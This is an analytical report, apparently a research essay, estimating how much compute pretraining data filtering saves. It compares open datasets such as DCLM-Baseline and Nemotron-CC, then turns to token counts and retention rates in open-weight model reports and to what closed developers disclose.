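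Sorscher and colleagues saw errors fall faster than a power law in image classifiers trained on three standard datasets, including ImageNet. But when they compared ten ways of ranking ImageNet's images, most worked poorly, and the best needed a lot of computation and a label for every image. In the best earlier result they cite, researchers dropped 20 percent of ImageNet without losing accuracy, a multiplier of only 1.25. Sorscher and colleagues' method, which needs less computation and no labels, performed about as well.

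#### Objections to the theory

Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that ranking by score fails when most of the data is discarded, which is when a large multiplier would require it to work best. They cite earlier experiments in which random selection beat most scoring methods when 30 percent or less of the data was kept. They also prove that, under certain conditions, selection by score leaves a performance gap even with unlimited data, while random selection does not.

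Selecting examples by score changes the mix the model trains on. The model learns to do well on the selected examples, and the settings that are best for those may not be best for the original data. As a partial fix, Ayed and Hayou spend 90 percent of the data budget on high-scoring examples and 10 percent on random ones. This helped on toy problems and looked promising on images, but they don't claim it reliably beats random selection.

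Their proofs carry over only partly to web text. They measure success on the same mix of data that the examples came from, but no one wants a language model that is good mainly at predicting raw Common Crawl, and filtering is often meant to change the mix. The objection matters more for broad tests, which fits Nait Saada and colleagues' results.

#### Evidence from language models

The language-model experiments show no sign of exponential improvement. The Apple researchers fitted ordinary power laws to every filtered dataset, and so did Ardalani and colleagues, whose compute exponents stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 whatever the filter. This doesn't by itself refute the theory, which predicts a power law for any filter that keeps a fixed share of the data.

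The evidence on how strictly to filter counts more directly against the theory, which predicts that the best share of text to keep shrinks as the training set grows. In the Apple experiments that share grew, although no run had to repeat text. It grew even when the researchers held the model's size fixed, which is closer to the theory's setup.

Difficulty is probably a less reliable sign of usefulness on the web than in the perceptron problem, where every label is correct and so a hard example is always informative. A web page that a language model finds hard to predict may be a scientific argument or a broken table, and perplexity filters do well by keeping the more predictable pages. SemDedup, which removes pages with similar meanings, scored slightly below the plain cleaning rules when Li and colleagues tested it. The SemDedup paper shares two authors with *Beyond neural scaling laws*.

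Even if someone found a ranking that worked as the theory requires, a fixed crawl would limit the gains. The exponential curve depends on choosing from an ever larger pool, and a selection can't contain more information than its pool.

### Estimates by size of run

For runs up to 10²² FLOP, we can estimate the total multiplier directly from BETR's savings and the range for cleaning. For larger runs, we need to know how quickly each of these gains shrinks with scale.

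The 2.4-fold saving estimated for a 15-trillion-token run assumes that a filtered token is still worth 2.6 ordinary ones at that length. In the Apple experiments, DCLM-Baseline's classifier reduced the tokens needed by a factor of 4.8, but the factor fell to 2.5 when the run was ten times longer. If it halved again, it would be about 1.3 at around 15 trillion tokens. For 100 trillion tokens, the estimates range from 1.5 down to 1. The low end is 1 because the formula fitted to Nemotron-CC implies that a developer should drop the quality filter above 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

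Cleaning reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.2 to 7.7 in small runs of around 10²² FLOP, and Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that this gain should disappear by about 10³⁰ FLOP. If the logarithm of the factor falls linearly with the logarithm of compute between those two points, the factor would be 1.8 to 2.9 for a compute-optimal run on 15 trillion tokens and 1.4 to 1.9 for one on 100 trillion.

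The straight line is the weakest assumption, because no one has measured the saving from cleaning at any point along it. The table also treats the gains from cleaning and from the quality filter as independent. Errors of a factor of 2 are likely in the last column, especially for the larger runs.

| Run | Test | Saving over the cleaned pool | Calculated saving over the raw pool |
|---|---|---|---|
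| Up to 10²² FLOP | One narrow benchmark | Often above 10 (calculated from measured scores) | Not estimated |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Ten benchmarks that the filter targeted | 4.7 (measured) | 15 to 36 |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Ten benchmarks that it did not target | 3.1 (measured) | 10 to 24 |
| 15 trillion tokens, 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Broad English benchmarks | 1.3 to 2.4 (calculated) | 2 to 7 |
| 100 trillion tokens, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Broad English benchmarks | 1 to 1.5 (calculated) | 1.4 to 3 |
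| About 10³⁰ FLOP | Loss on English web and educational text | Not estimated | About 1 (extrapolated by Mohri and colleagues) |

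## How much of the gain have open datasets taken?

Open datasets probably already provide most of the computational savings that text selection can offer in small training runs. To reach the same scores on general tests in a controlled experiment, models trained on text chosen by the classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset from 2024, needed only 1.2 to 1.6 times as much computation as models trained on text chosen by the best method. Gains before 2024 are harder to measure because successive public datasets differ in much more than their filters.

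### Seven recipes and seven datasets

The broadest comparison is the experiment behind the 12-fold gain in the previous section. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one open model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. A recipe covers everything about training except the text, including the network's design and the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb.

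Patel and Han worked out the multipliers in four steps:

1. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and used several random seeds to reduce noise.
2. They scored each model on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.
3. They compared scores across budgets to see how much computation each combination needs for a given score.
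4. The ratio between two datasets under the same recipe gives the data multiplier, and the ratio between two recipes on the same dataset gives the model multiplier.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of new datasets cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, an average of 1.51 times a year. Six years of new recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, an average of 1.24 times a year.

Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data, dividing 12.0 by 3.7. Because savings multiply, counting doublings is a fairer comparison. A factor of 12.0 is 3.6 doublings and a factor of 3.7 is 1.9, so data accounts for about two thirds of the total.

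The effects of recipe and dataset hardly interact. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each dataset explains 88 percent of the variance in scores. The remaining 12 percent is noise plus any interaction. A developer would therefore gain about as much from new data with an old recipe as with a new recipe, and the split of the gain between data and models depends little on which one the developer upgrades first.

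### What the factor of 12 includes

The models were tiny, since a compute-optimal run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains only about 290 million parameters. The largest pretraining runs use an estimated 50 million times as much computation. The advantage of filtered text shrinks in longer runs, as it did in Apple's experiments, while improvements to models tend to help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes 89 percent of the efficiency gains it could explain to changes that help more as models grow. The same experiment at a larger scale would probably attribute less of the gain to data.

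Patel and Han expect this too. They add that a multiplier measured at a fixed small budget leaves out the main contribution of model research, which was to make very large runs possible. Long runs on many chips can become unstable or run out of memory, and much architecture work has gone into preventing that.

Some of the points are also extrapolated. The budgets span a factor of 100, and the 2019 dataset would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 12 times the largest run in the experiment, to match the 2025 dataset's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

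Progress between years was uneven. The Pile did poorly, probably because it contains a lot of scientific text and code, which help little with easy multiple-choice questions. Xie and colleagues found that a model did better when most of its training tokens came from The Pile's Common Crawl extract.

The baseline, OpenWebText, is the biggest problem in estimating how much of the 12-fold gain came from selection. Reddit users had already chosen its pages, so part of the gain comes from access to other pages and from better text extraction, though the gain might have looked larger against a raw crawl. OpenWebText's small size matters less. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP needs about 20 billion tokens, or a little over two passes over its 9 billion, and by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, two passes are almost as good as the same amount of new text.

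### Datasets compared under one recipe

Li and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of selection with their 7-billion-parameter runs. They trained on the same number of tokens from each of several public datasets, using about 600 times the computation of Patel and Han's largest runs. The last column of the table converts the scores to computation at the rough rate used earlier, 2 CORE points per doubling.

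| Training text | CORE score | Calculated saving over C4 |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | 34.2 | 1 |
| Dolma (2023) | 35.0 | 1.3 |
| RedPajama (2023) | 35.3 | 1.5 |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | 36.9 | 2.5 |
| Text chosen by DCLM-Baseline's classifier (2024) | 41.0 | About 10 |

A factor of 10 between C4 and DCLM-Baseline's classifier is close to Patel and Han's 12, although the two estimates start from different datasets. The conversion from scores to savings is crude. In another comparison by Li and colleagues, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1, which would make the saving a factor of about 30.

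These datasets come from different crawls, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of selection either. C4 covers a single month. Dolma, RedPajama and The Pile mix web pages with books, code and scientific papers, and all three scored lower than RefinedWeb, which contains only web pages.

The gains in the table also seem to have come unevenly, rather than at a steady 1.51 times a year. Four years of work after C4 saved a factor of about 2.5 in total, and the quality classifier then saved another factor of 4 in about a year.

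The gains may have shrunk since then. In the next controlled comparison, in 2025, the Apple team's benchmark-targeted selection saved at most 1.6 times more than DCLM-Baseline's classifier on tests it had not targeted. Ultra-FineWeb, also from 2025, selects text by more than its resemblance to good examples. According to Patel and Han, datasets of this generation use classifiers trained to predict which text will improve a model in practice. Testing Ultra-FineWeb against DCLM-Baseline on the same starting pool would show whether that helps.

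### Contests and cost comparisons

Public contests could in principle separate the effect of better data from that of other improvements. In the best-known one, the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants have raced since May 2024 to train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to a target loss. The rules fix the dataset, so none of the progress comes from better text.

In the DCLM benchmark, by contrast, only the text may change. But it measures the score at the end of a run, so estimating a saving in computation from its results requires a conversion like the one above. There seems to be no public race to a fixed score in which only the dataset may change.

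The nearest substitute is nanochat, a small open project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2's CORE score for about $73 of computing, whereas he estimates that GPT-2 cost $43,000 to train in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests how that 600-fold saving might break down:

- a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware
- a factor of 5 from better learning algorithms
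- a factor of 2.5 from software tuned to the chips
- a factor of 8 from replacing GPT-2's web text with FineWeb-Edu

The factor of 8 is a guess by Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models and did not check the breakdown in detail. It is still the same order of magnitude as the 12 that Patel and Han measured, and both figures start from nearly the same text, since OpenWebText is an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. Anyone could test the guess cheaply by training nanochat on OpenWebText.

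Other comparisons between published models are harder to interpret. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, reaches a given HellaSwag score with roughly a tenth of the computation used by Cerebras-GPT or Pythia, both from 2023. The reader took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books as The Pile, which the other two used. Either explanation is possible because the models differ in both recipe and data. Patel and Han's grid avoids this problem, which is its main strength, though its models are small.

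### How much is left for a better filter?

One way to estimate the unused part is to measure how much the best measured selection adds to the best open filter. The Apple experiments are the most useful for this because they apply DCLM-Baseline's classifier and benchmark-targeted selection (BETR) to the same pools. The table repeats their savings over each pool without selection, and the last column compares those savings in doublings. On the first row, for example, the classifier's 2.6-fold saving is 1.4 doublings and BETR's 3.1-fold saving is 1.6, so the classifier had taken 84 percent of the best measured saving.

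| Pool and target of the best selection | DCLM-Baseline's classifier | Best measured selection | Factor left | Share taken, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned 24-trillion-token pool, other benchmarks | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 84% |
| Nemotron-CC, other benchmarks | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 58% |
| Cleaned 24-trillion-token pool, the test benchmarks | 2.6 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 62% |
| Nemotron-CC, the test benchmarks | 1.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 41% |

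The first two rows are the better guide to general ability. Their remaining factor of 1.2 to 1.6 equals five to fourteen months of progress at Patel and Han's average rate of 1.51 times a year. The 1.8 to 2.5 in the lower rows equals only a year and a half to a little over two years.

The table leaves out the cleaning rules because both methods start from cleaned text. Including them would raise the shares. If cleaning saves a factor of 3.2 to 7.7, as estimated in the previous section, open filters would have taken more than 90 percent of the doublings on the larger pool when BETR targets other benchmarks, and about 80 percent when it targets the test benchmarks.

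The real remainder could be larger than 1.2 to 1.6 for three reasons. First, BETR is only a lower bound on the ceiling. If a perfect ranking saved twice as much, the remainder would be 2.4 to 3.2. Second, Li and colleagues developed DCLM-Baseline's classifier with a test suite that includes most of the ten benchmarks, while BETR in the upper rows did not target those benchmarks, so the comparison favors the open filter. Third, Nemotron-CC's own high-quality part did slightly worse than DCLM-Baseline's classifier, so a developer who simply downloads an open dataset may not get the best open filter for that pool.

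All of this applies to small runs. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, the total saving over cleaned text is probably a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, which leaves little room for a better classifier to improve on it. The run would also have to repeat DCLM-Baseline several times, so its developer would probably gain more by adjusting the strictness of an existing filter to suit the run's length.

Patel and Han draw a wider conclusion from the fixed supply of pages. The web is not growing fast enough to replace the text developers have already used, and curation can improve a fixed body of text only so far. They argue that if machine-written text turns out to be of limited use, the main source of pretraining progress will stall. They say they have no particular reason to expect this and did not test machine-written text. The small factor left in the table supports their argument about selection but has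 no bearing on the rest.

### Does "algorithmic progress" mean data?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computation and algorithmic progress, which covers everything else. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, argues that a large part of algorithmic progress is really progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, an open model that performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same design. He credits the difference almost entirely to training text that matches the skills developers want.

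Before Patel and Han's results, Millidge suggested a similar test that crossed old and new recipes with old and new data, and said he would bet on the data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, he would have been right. But his claim is much broader than filtering, because it also covers synthetic text, answers written by paid experts and training environments for reinforcement learning, none of which is selected from a crawl.

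Patel's earlier view is just as broad. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that open models lag closed ones by only a few months because rivals can copy data, but not training tricks, by training on a model's outputs through a public interface. If he is right, that explains why copying is easy, but it gives no reason to think that web filters in particular can improve much further.

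Millidge compares the gains to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over generations, which some psychologists attribute to familiarity with the kind of question on the tests. He expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about things no one measures, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Penedo and colleagues' comparison of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu showed that filtering alone has a similar effect. Some of the 12-fold gain is therefore a shift in what models are good at, which an average of multiple-choice scores doesn't separate from overall improvement.

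### Can studies of loss detect better data?

Data selection appears to matter much less when progress is measured by loss. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues traced a factor of 6,930 to specific changes, such as the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That leaves a factor of about 3.2 unexplained, and they list data selection as one of several possible causes.

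The paper's method measures loss, not performance on tasks, so one of the paper's authors has rejected the conclusion that better data contributed at most a factor of 3 in eleven years. Byrnes makes the same objection to using such estimates for data, arguing that better training text barely improves a model's loss on a fixed collection of documents, even when it greatly improves benchmark scores.

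Wettig and colleagues' experiments support him, and even suggest that a useful filter can appear harmful. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised their benchmark average, but the perplexities they measured on ordinary web pages correspond to a rise in loss from 2.49 to 2.69. A study that evaluated models only on those pages would conclude that the filter made them worse.

The result depends on which text the researchers hold out. Mohri and colleagues included educational pages in their test texts, and their filtered datasets beat the raw sample in small runs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI proposes held-out loss as a shared measure of pretraining progress, arguing that benchmarks saturate and loss is likely to stay informative. But OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham,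 2026). A developer could lower that loss by increasing the share of code in the training text, which might not improve scores on a test of general knowledge.

Loss on fixed text can therefore detect gains from better data, but only for text like the test set. Gundlach and colleagues' leftover factor of 3.2 is therefore not a useful limit on how much filters have improved benchmark scores. Their work also ends in the first half of 2023, before FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline existed, so it would have missed the largest step in the table of datasets even with a better measure. Benchmark studies overstate the gains, because they can't distinguish a filter that suits the tests from one that makes a model more capable in general.

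### Could automated researchers speed this up?

If better datasets come from running experiments, AI systems that can run experiments might find them faster, argues Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in the *Ryan Greenblatt* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He distinguishes paying experts to write examples from changes like the move from OpenWebText to FineWeb, which he considers closer to an algorithmic improvement, of a kind "you can study with some GPUs". He thinks that very little of the improvement in pretraining data since 2019 came from paying experts, and that most of it came from learning which text helps and from tedious work on filters.

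Greenblatt also acknowledges that the internet has become a richer source because more people now post on it, but he expects this to matter much less than better scraping and curation. Patel and Han accept his point and write that data progress could speed up a lot once AI systems automate AI research.

The history of filters supports Greenblatt's view. Li and colleagues reached DCLM-Baseline by trying many recipes on small models, and Engstrom and colleagues found useful passages that no human reader would have chosen. An automated researcher could try thousands of such recipes, but it would also inherit the weakness of small experiments. Magnusson and colleagues' tests with 150-million-parameter models identified the better of two datasets only about 80 percent of the time. The best filter also becomes less strict as training runs grow. Greenblatt himself says decisions about large experiments,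 where developers get only a few tries, are the hardest part of AI research to verify.

Faster research would also bring open datasets to the ceiling sooner, without raising it. If only a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 remains on general tests, automated researchers working only on selection would soon run out of gains, and would do better to look for new text or ways to improve existing text.

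## How much of the gain have frontier developers taken?

Frontier developers can copy any open filter, so they have probably taken at least as much of the gain as open datasets have. Nobody outside these companies can check this directly. Open-weight developers, who release their models' parameters, usually publish the number of training tokens and name some of their filters, but they rarely publish the share of the crawl they kept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the parameters of their main models private, disclose even less.

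### Token counts in open-weight reports

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to its 2024 report. Roughly half were general text, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code, and 8 percent text in languages other than English. Meta filtered with a fastText classifier to find pages Wikipedia might cite, and with slower neural-network classifiers trained on Llama 2's judgments. The report doesn't give the share of text that the filters kept.

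Later reports follow the same form. Three Chinese developers reported their training totals: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15.5 trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and 36 trillion, in 119 languages, for Alibaba's Qwen3. DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion. Nvidia used 25 trillion for the models in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and 20 trillion for the one in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models, four of which trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The Korean company SK Telecom used 8.2 trillion, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

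Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, so the table counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. The last two columns are calculated, and the computation figures come from the 6ND formula.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
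| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 480 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen3, largest version (2025) | 36 trillion | 22 billion | 1,600 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 25 trillion | 3.2 billion | 7,800 | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 25 trillion | 12 billion | 2,100 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 20 trillion | 55 billion | 360 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
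| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 8.2 trillion | 33 billion | 250 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | 22 trillion | 32 billion | 690 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Token counts have roughly doubled since Llama 3, while tokens per active parameter have risen about tenfold or more in most of the later models. Llama 3.1 405B still has the most computation in the table, at one-thirteenth of the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest pretraining runs. Open-weight reports therefore describe much smaller runs than closed developers may be doing.

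### Stated retention rates

SK Telecom gives an unusually detailed account of its filtering. It had about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text, but its budget was roughly 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. It chose to train on about half of the text, in this way:

1. A small classifier, distilled from a larger model's grades, scored every page for educational value and difficulty.
2. In the first stage of training, the company sorted pages into 26 everyday topics and set a separate cut-off for educational value in each.
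3. In later stages, it sorted the pages into 14 academic and professional fields, counted difficulty as well as educational value, and raised the cut-offs.

It set looser cut-offs in fields where rare knowledge matters, which is a form of the quota method that Wettig and colleagues tested.

| Source | Tokens available | Kept in the first stage | Kept in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 9.1 trillion | 3.68 trillion (40%) | 0.22 trillion (2.4%) |
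| Korean web | 1.37 trillion | 1.12 trillion (82%) | 0.06 trillion (4%) |

The 40 percent is a share of English text that came mainly from Nemotron-CC, which is already filtered, not a share of the raw crawl. The 3.68 trillion tokens equal 1.5 percent of DCLM-Pool, close to DCLM-Baseline's 1.6 percent. This compares only their sizes, because the English text includes rewrites and pages from newer crawls. The company kept twice as large a share of its Korean text, of which it had much less.

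SK Telecom credits better data for much of its progress. A.X K2 trained on fewer tokens than the company's earlier model, which used about 10 trillion, yet beat it by more than 30 points on some benchmarks. But A.X K2 also has a third more experts (the blocks of parameters that a mixture-of-experts model switches between), a changed design and far more training text about software and tool use, so comparing the two models doesn't yield a multiplier for filtering.

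*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers started from 104 Common Crawl archives covering 2013 to 2024. Hand-written rules removed 76 percent of the pool, and an English filter removed another 2.5 percent, leaving 21.5 percent before deduplication and quality classifiers. That is close to the 19.9 percent of documents that Li and colleagues had left at the same point. In Mohri and colleagues' sample, an English filter alone removed 72 percent of the tokens. The *Olmo 3* filter removed far less because most of the pages it would reject had already failed the hand-written rules. A single filter's retention rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which filters ran before it.

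### Keep the middling pages or repeat the best?

A developer who needs more text than a strict filter supplies can loosen the filter or repeat the best pages. Open-weight developers have done both, sometimes with the same text.

Nemotron-CC makes the comparison possible because its builders sorted every page from 99 Common Crawl archives into one of five quality tiers, according to *daVinci-LLM* (2026). For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia kept the top three tiers, the lowest of which it calls medium quality. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a training run that excluded the medium tier and repeated the highest-quality pages and the machine-written text for several epochs. The first phase of that run used about 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

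Both choices are reasonable, since repeating pages a few times does little harm. The medium tier may hold rare facts that the best pages lack, but training on it uses computation that could go to better pages.

Like SK Telecom, many developers tighten the filter during training instead of choosing a single cut-off, so a single retention rate can't describe their runs. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety, then on 5 trillion chosen for quality. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it made the switch after 94 percent of the run.

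Several other developers aim to remove bad pages and keep the rest:

- The Korean developers of the model in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) set their cut-offs to drop clearly poor Korean text. They cite Nait Saada and colleagues' finding that most of the gain comes from removing bad pages.
- The developers in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) cleaned most of their text with hand-written rules. They used classifiers sparingly because a classifier can pass its own bias on to the dataset.
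- For DeepSeek-V4, the company describes a filter against pages that software produced in bulk from templates. It also enlarged its multilingual text to capture rare knowledge from different cultures.

The Index developers' choice conflicts with the experiments on scale, because their model has only 1.9 billion parameters and trained on 2.8 trillion tokens. Under the rule that the Apple team fitted to a model of fixed size, their model would train on about the best 11 percent of Nemotron-CC. But that rule comes from English benchmarks, and nearly half of the Index text is Chinese.

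*GLM-5* (2026) went further and searched the rejected pages. It added a second DCLM-style classifier, which compares whole sentences by meaning, to find good pages that the standard classifiers had missed. Another classifier, trained on Wikipedia entries and labels from a language model, looked for factual knowledge in pages of medium to low quality. Both address known weaknesses of a single strict filter, which can miss good pages and lose rare facts. None of these developers' choices seems to have had a controlled test at full scale, so the computation they saved remains unknown.

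### What a token count implies

If a developer doesn't state its retention rate, an outsider can't work it out from the length of the training run alone. A run of 15 trillion tokens could mean that the developer kept 6 percent of a 240-trillion-token pool and trained on those tokens once, or that it kept 1.6 percent, as DCLM-Baseline did, and trained on them about four times.

The share of the pool that a developer kept is

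T × w × h / (e × P)

where T is the length of the run, w is the share of its tokens from web crawls, h is the share of those that people wrote, e is the average number of passes, and P is the size of the pool. Developers usually publish only T.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is a rare case in which w is also known. Crawled pages and rewrites of them made up about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38 percent of the last 5 trillion, a total of 9.25 trillion. The table starts with the simplest reading and adds one correction in each row. The last three corrections are assumptions, although the pool of 360 trillion tokens follows from Common Crawl's 300 billion pages at 1,200 tokens each.

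| Reading of the 20 trillion tokens | Implied share of the pool kept |
|---|---|
| All web text, used once, from a pool of 240 trillion | 8.3% |
| Only 9.25 trillion from the web | 3.9% |
| Half of the web text is machine rewrites | 1.9% |
| The run uses each original page twice | 1.0% |
| The pool holds 360 trillion tokens | 0.6% |

The first and last readings differ by a factor of 13, a range that includes filters much looser and much stricter than DCLM-Baseline.

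Other sources of text also widen the range. The developers of K2-Horizon used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pretraining. If all of them belong to the 22-trillion-token corpus, only about 12 trillion are left for web pages, code and everything else. Adding good French or Korean pages has the opposite effect, because the developer keeps more of the crawl without loosening the English filter. Private crawls and licensed archives change the pool, and developers rarely disclose their size.

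Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared.

The calculation doesn't fit some runs. Nvidia distilled the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) from a larger Nemotron 3 model over 1 trillion tokens. Dividing 1 trillion by 240 trillion would suggest an extremely strict filter, but they learned from the larger model's predictions as well as from the text.

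### Are these runs large enough for loose filters?

Loose filters need long training runs and large models, and the size of a mixture-of-experts model depends on whether one counts all its parameters or only the active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 670 tokens per active parameter, close to the 600 per parameter in the projection by Mohri and colleagues. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters gives 21 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the compute-optimal ratio.

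The recommended share of data to keep depends heavily on whether the training budget is counted in FLOP or tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 10²⁵ FLOP and 33 trillion tokens. For that many FLOP, the Apple team's rule for models that grow with the budget is to keep about 70 percent of Nemotron-CC. For that many tokens, the team's rule for a model of fixed size is to keep 15 percent. Nobody has shown which rule suits a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

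DeepSeek's results suggest that a model's total size matters for rare knowledge. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on nearly the same number of tokens, but Pro has almost four times as many active parameters as Flash and almost six times as many in total. On MMLU, the Pro base model scored 90.1 percent and the Flash base model 88.7. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, Pro scored 55.2 percent and Flash 30.1. A larger model can evidently store much more of what rare pages contain, so its developer has more reason to keep those pages.

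Scarcity has an effect in the same direction, but a small one at this scale. If half of a 33-trillion-token run comes from the web, the developer needs 16.5 trillion web tokens, or 4.3 passes over DCLM-Baseline. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the repetition wastes about 8 percent of them. The strictly filtered text would beat the cleaned 24-trillion-token pool even if its advantage per token were only a factor of 1.3. The loss from repetition would be larger if DCLM-Baseline's near-duplicates count as repeats.

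A run at the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be very different. At 600 tokens per parameter, the 6ND formula becomes C = D²/100, which gives about 224 trillion tokens, nearly the whole of DCLM-Pool. If half of them came from the web, the developer would need about 29 passes through DCLM-Baseline. Those passes would be worth about 53 trillion fresh tokens, compared with about 102 trillion for the same amount of training on the cleaned pool. The strict filter would therefore be better only if each of its tokens were worth more than 1.9 ordinary ones, and its advantage probably falls below that in such a long run.

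Closed developers at that scale may therefore be better off with loose quality filters. They may also train with far fewer tokens per parameter, which would ease the shortage of text. Either way, their training runs are far below the 10³⁰ FLOP at which unfiltered text might work better than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP runs by 2030, a tenth of that.

### What closed developers disclose

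Model documents from three closed developers name kinds of filtering but don't give token counts, pool sizes or retention rates. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) mentions filtering to maintain data quality and reduce personal information. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) mentions deduplication and classification. Google's 2025 model cards for Gemini 2.5 list deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering.

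Disclosure laws require developers to publish more, but not the numbers needed to estimate how much they have gained from filtering. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers the main data sources and the most heavily used web domains, but gives the amount of text only in broad bands, the highest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens. Every model in the table of token counts except A.X K2 would fall into that band.

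California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to state whether they cleaned or processed their datasets and why, and to give the number of data points, although a general range is enough. A company can comply without revealing how much text its filters removed.

Court records have revealed more about developers' data sources than about their filters. In a copyright case brought by authors, a June 2025 ruling found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. At an assumed 100,000 tokens per book, seven million copies would hold about 700 billion tokens, compared with roughly 1 trillion in DCLM-Baseline without near-duplicates. Many of the copies may be duplicates, though, and Anthropic did not necessarily train on all of them. A developer with hundreds of billions of tokens of edited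 prose has less need for the best web pages.

### Ahead of open datasets, or filtering less?

Closed developers are probably ahead because they can test filters in much larger runs than academic groups can and use strong private models to grade pages. Open-weight reports describe methods more elaborate than DCLM-Baseline's single classifier, including SK Telecom's separate cut-offs and GLM-5's search for missed knowledge. K2-Horizon's developers chose their mixture by the benchmark scores they predicted at full scale, which addresses the main weakness of small experiments. Companies with larger budgets could use all of these methods.

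*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues, like Patel, that rivals can copy a released model through its outputs. It concludes that a developer gets a lasting advantage only from models and datasets it keeps in-house. The essay gives no figures for filtering, and most of its examples concern code, mathematics and synthetic text.

For outsiders, strong benchmark scores are poor evidence of a better web filter, because other training text can raise them quickly. In a test for Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia trained a base model on another 100 billion tokens, once with synthetic questions modelled on public datasets and once without. Adding the questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9 percent.

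The evidence that large developers filter less is more direct, since several describe keeping medium-quality pages or removing only the worst. But a looser filter doesn't mean a developer has taken less of the gain. In a very long training run, a developer who keeps 10 percent of the crawl may be closer to the ceiling than one who keeps 1.6 percent.

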